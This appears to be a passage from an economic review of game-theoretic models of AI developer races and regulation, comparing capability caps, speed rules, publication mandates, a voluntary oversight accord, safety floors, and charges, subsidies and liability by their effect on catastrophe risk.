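| Rule | Risk | First developer's payoff | Second developer's payoff |
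|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Cap of 0.03 on both | 3.0% | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Cap of 0.03 on the first only | 6.4% | 0.056 | 0.191 |

Both developers prefer the common cap to no rule, but each would rather be exempt while the other is capped, and neither would accept being the only one capped. With one developer exempt, a regulator could still reduce the risk to 3 per cent, but only by capping the other at about 0.004, which would leave the capped developer a 12 per cent chance of winning the prize.

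With three developers, a partial rule can be worse than none. If none is capped, the risk is 7.3 per cent. If a cap of 0.03 binds two of them, the third raises the risk to 7.5 per cent, because each further step gains it more against weaker rivals. A cap of 0.01 on the same two would lower the risk to 5.6 per cent. A national rule has this structure when there is a strong competitor abroad, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

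### Three reasons to hurry

The cap in the running example applies to the technology itself, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, studies a rule on speed. In the model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and each laboratory chooses how much of the rest goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

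Delay is useful in the model because safety knowledge accumulates over time. Gan measures the benefit of one more month of delay as the resulting fall in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. He then asks how large that benefit must be for a laboratory to accept the extra month.

A laboratory that delays alone by a month has two losses. Its rewards arrive a month later, which costs it 0.25 per cent of their value. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, which in an even race costs another 2.5 per cent. In return, it reduces only the third of the total hazard that comes from its own work. A month's delay by the whole industry would therefore have to cut the hazard by

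3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

before a single laboratory would accept its own part of it. If a common rule delays all three together, nobody loses ground in the contest and the whole hazard falls, so a cut of 0.25 per cent is enough.

The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between the two thresholds. The other 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because a laboratory deciding whether to delay alone ignores the safety its delay would give the other two.

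| Who chooses the pace | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, without the hazard externality | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| The same, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

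How much of the risk comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 39 per cent. The two forces multiply each other, so neither figure is the right one, and Gan also reports their average, 65 per cent.

If only one laboratory adopts the common-rule pace, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule, close to the figure for the one-sided cap in the running example.

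### What the figures rest on

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are scenario values from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and then sets the sensitivity of the contest so that they choose to do so. The model therefore shows how sensitive the contest would have to be for competition to make laboratories this fast, but not that competition actually does so. At the fitted sensitivity, a laboratory a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, which is not an extreme assumption.

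| Change to the inputs | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule | Gap closed by removing the contest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% | 91% |
| Takeoff at full speed takes 36 months | 75% | 3.8% | 92% |
| Safety research is 25% more productive | 66% | 4.9% | 92% |
| The prize is a quarter of total value, not half | 49% | 5.8% | 86% |
| Risk at full speed is 25% | 25% | 3.8% | 69% |

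A common rule keeps its advantage under all these changes, ranging from 21 to 71 percentage points. The importance of the contest is less robust, and its average share falls to 44 per cent when the full-speed risk is 25 per cent. The method fails if that risk is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the externality alone would push laboratories past the assumed pace. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, which is below this threshold, though the survey questions were not about a takeoff at full speed. The method also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months.

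The assumption that safety knowledge grows with time matters more than any of these. Without it, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so over the 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, while the laboratories used 0.06 per cent of it for capability research. The rule would be close to a ban, and the reward for breaking it would keep growing. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to this pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The rule maximises only the laboratories' joint payoff. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower pace, and the benefits of better AI, which would favour a faster one. Han and colleagues count the benefits of speed, which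 is why they find that regulating a short race helps only at intermediate levels of risk.

### Publishing every finding

In the model, having every laboratory publish its capability findings immediately would work as a substitute for a common rule. All of them would then work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. A laboratory's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so the laboratory would make the same trade-off between them as a common rule. Gan concludes that laboratories would slow to the same 0.06 per cent.

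The result requires complete and immediate publication. A delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private restores the reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. This omission is serious because the slowdown depends on a fixed group in which everyone contributes and holds back. An outsider that could build on the published work without publishing its own would be in the same position as the exempt developer.

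Openness about safety spending is a different policy. It reveals no capability findings, so it removes neither the contest nor the externality.

### An accord that leaves speed free

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. According to Gan, who quotes its text, it asks each company for four layers of oversight:

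- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

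Most critics object that the accord is voluntary. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, points out that the accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the accord will slow nobody until companies lose more from safety failures than they gain from racing. Gan goes further, arguing that even if the four layers became law, each laboratory would still choose its own speed and would gain as much as before from going faster.

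In the model, audits can reduce the risk of catastrophe only by raising safety effort. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the laboratories would respond by racing harder, a form of risk compensation, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4.1 per cent.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the figure of 53.6 per cent is not a forecast, because it comes from an unrealistic part of the model. The racing laboratories put 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research, which together with the safety share leaves nothing for customers. No real company could afford that, but the model does not count service revenue. For the same reason, a laboratory that could choose its own safety share would move computing power from customers to safety even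 without an audit.

Gan may also underrate what audits can do. He does not model the audit process, so no auditor delays a release in his model. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so audits that reveal each company's progress to the others could slow a race without any limit on speed. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it does little to help rivals trust each other.

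### A compulsory wait, and who gains from it

Amodei's November proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* do address speed. Besides requiring risk assessments and outside testing, he would let the government block risky training and have laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A compulsory wait is a common rule in Gan's sense, though a mild one. By interpolation between Gan's results, a single delay of two or three months would lower the risk from 75 to about 70 per cent. If the rule applied to several generations of AI models and the waits added up to a year, the risk could fall to about 47 per cent.

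Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that such rules serve the companies they regulate, for instance by keeping out smaller competitors.

The running example suggests that companies could have both an honest and a self-serving reason to want rules. The common cap raises each developer's payoff from 0.108 to 0.164, a gain of 0.056, even when there is no newcomer to exclude. But if a third developer joined under the same cap, each payoff would fall to 0.099. Keeping the newcomer out is therefore worth 0.065 to each of the first two, slightly more than the gain from the cap.

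Support from large companies is thus poor evidence for or against a rule, and the rule's form is a better guide. A limit that reduces every developer's chance of winning by the same amount can do little to exclude anyone. A licence or an audit with a high fixed cost burdens small firms most. Whether excluding small firms would reduce the risk depends on whether developers share a critical level, as the results on market size showed.

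Competition law raises a related problem, since companies that agree to slow down are restricting what they offer. Gan suggests that regulators should distinguish standards for safety and for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. He adds that his model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### When a safety floor lowers safety

A rule can also fail because it binds the wrong firm. For many AI products, one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule binding only the second company can make the final product less safe.

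In the simplest version of their game, the upstream developer first brings the technology to a safety level u. The downstream firm then raises it to a final level s. Customers pay for safety, so revenue equals s, and each firm's cost is the square of its own contribution. If they share the revenue equally,

upstream payoff = 0.5s − u²

downstream payoff = 0.5s − (s − u)².

With no rule, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to safety however much the upstream developer contributes, because at that point another unit of safety costs the firm as much as it brings in. The upstream developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm's payoff is 0.1875.

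Now the regulator requires a final safety of at least 0.49 and holds only the downstream firm responsible. The upstream developer can cut its contribution to zero, because the downstream firm must make up the difference and still just breaks even. It keeps half the revenue and spends nothing, so the upstream developer's payoff rises to 0.245, while final safety falls to 0.49.

| Rule | Upstream contribution | Downstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
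|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.60 on the downstream firm | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.50 upstream and 1.00 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The upstream developer gains by cutting its contribution whenever half of the floor exceeds 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this example. At 0.38, safety falls by almost a quarter. A floor above 0.50 raises safety, but it lets the upstream developer take nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however revenue is divided, some floor lowers safety as long as both firms get a share.

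Floors on both firms have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Without the floors, each firm does too little safety work because it gets only half the revenue from it. The firms could not solve this with a promise, because if the upstream developer contributed 0.50 voluntarily, the downstream firm would do best to add only 0.25. The downstream firm would then earn 0.313, while the upstream developer's payoff would fall to 0.125. The rule therefore works as a commitment device, a way of making promises binding.

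Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies openly call for regulation. The two firms in their model are partners in one product rather than rivals, but the racing developers in the running example have a similar motive, since each would accept the common cap but would refuse to restrain itself alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation, and that all three want independent testing. A company can sincerely ask for such rules while continuing to race, because doing both is its best choice until the rules exist.

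The backfiring result applies to safety that customers pay for. They may pay nothing for precautions against a catastrophe, in which case the upstream developer would have no voluntary contribution to withdraw, and a weak floor would at worst have no effect. The result is therefore a stronger warning about ordinary product safety than about the dangers in the racing models.

### Caps, charges, subsidies and liability

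Instead of setting a cap, a regulator can charge developers for looseness, pay them for safety or make them liable for the damage. In the running example, when every developer's looseness is 0.03, another unit of looseness gains a developer 3.23 through a better chance of winning and loses it 1.20 through added danger. A charge of 2.03 per unit offsets the difference, and so does a liability of 2.03 that every developer must pay after a catastrophe. Either one brings the best equilibrium to 3 per cent, as the cap does.

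| Rule | Risk, best equilibrium | Risk, loosest equilibrium | Each developer's payoff | Best equilibrium if the danger is twice as great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 90% | 0.108 | 7.7% |
| Cap of 0.03 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.164 | 6.0% |
| Charge of 2.03 per unit of looseness | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.103 | 4.3% |
| Liability of 2.03 after a catastrophe | 3.0% | 90% | 0.103 | 3.0% |

The cap is the only one of these rules that developers prefer to no rule, unless the regulator returns the money from the charge. It is also the most vulnerable to the regulator underestimating the danger. The last column assumes that each unit of looseness is twice as dangerous as the regulator thought and that the developers know it. Under a charge or liability, they respond by choosing less looseness, but under the cap they still go up to 0.03.

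Liability looks best in that column, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, it doesn't affect the reckless equilibria, since a developer with a reckless rival faces the same liability whatever it does. Second, the threat must be credible, but the liability here is twice as bad for a developer as the catastrophe itself, and a company destroyed by a catastrophe cannot pay. Liability can work for accidents that leave the company solvent. It can also work if the regulator collects in advance, for example through compulsory insurance, but a premium that rises with looseness is in effect a charge.

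A subsidy of 2.03 for each unit of looseness given up, counted from the ceiling of 0.9, would also produce a risk of 3 per cent. It would cost about 1.77 per developer, more than four times what winning is worth to each, because most of the money would reward restraint that the developers would have shown anyway. Subsidies are more useful where safety itself is expensive. In the version where safety costs 0.5 per unit, a subsidy that covers this cost lowers the risk from 12.5 to 7.7 per cent, but the developers then race as they would if safety were free.

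A regulator that uses charges or subsidies must also know what it is charging for or subsidizing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that a higher price for all computing power can make a race more dangerous, because developers cut back on safety work too.

A charge on performance alone would avoid this problem. With the values used earlier for their model, halving only the computing power used for performance would raise the odds of avoiding a disaster by 68 per cent if performance is very dangerous (t = 1.5) and by 19 per cent if it is less dangerous (t = 0.5). But safety and performance work run on the same chips, so a developer charged only for performance work would have good reason to call it safety work.
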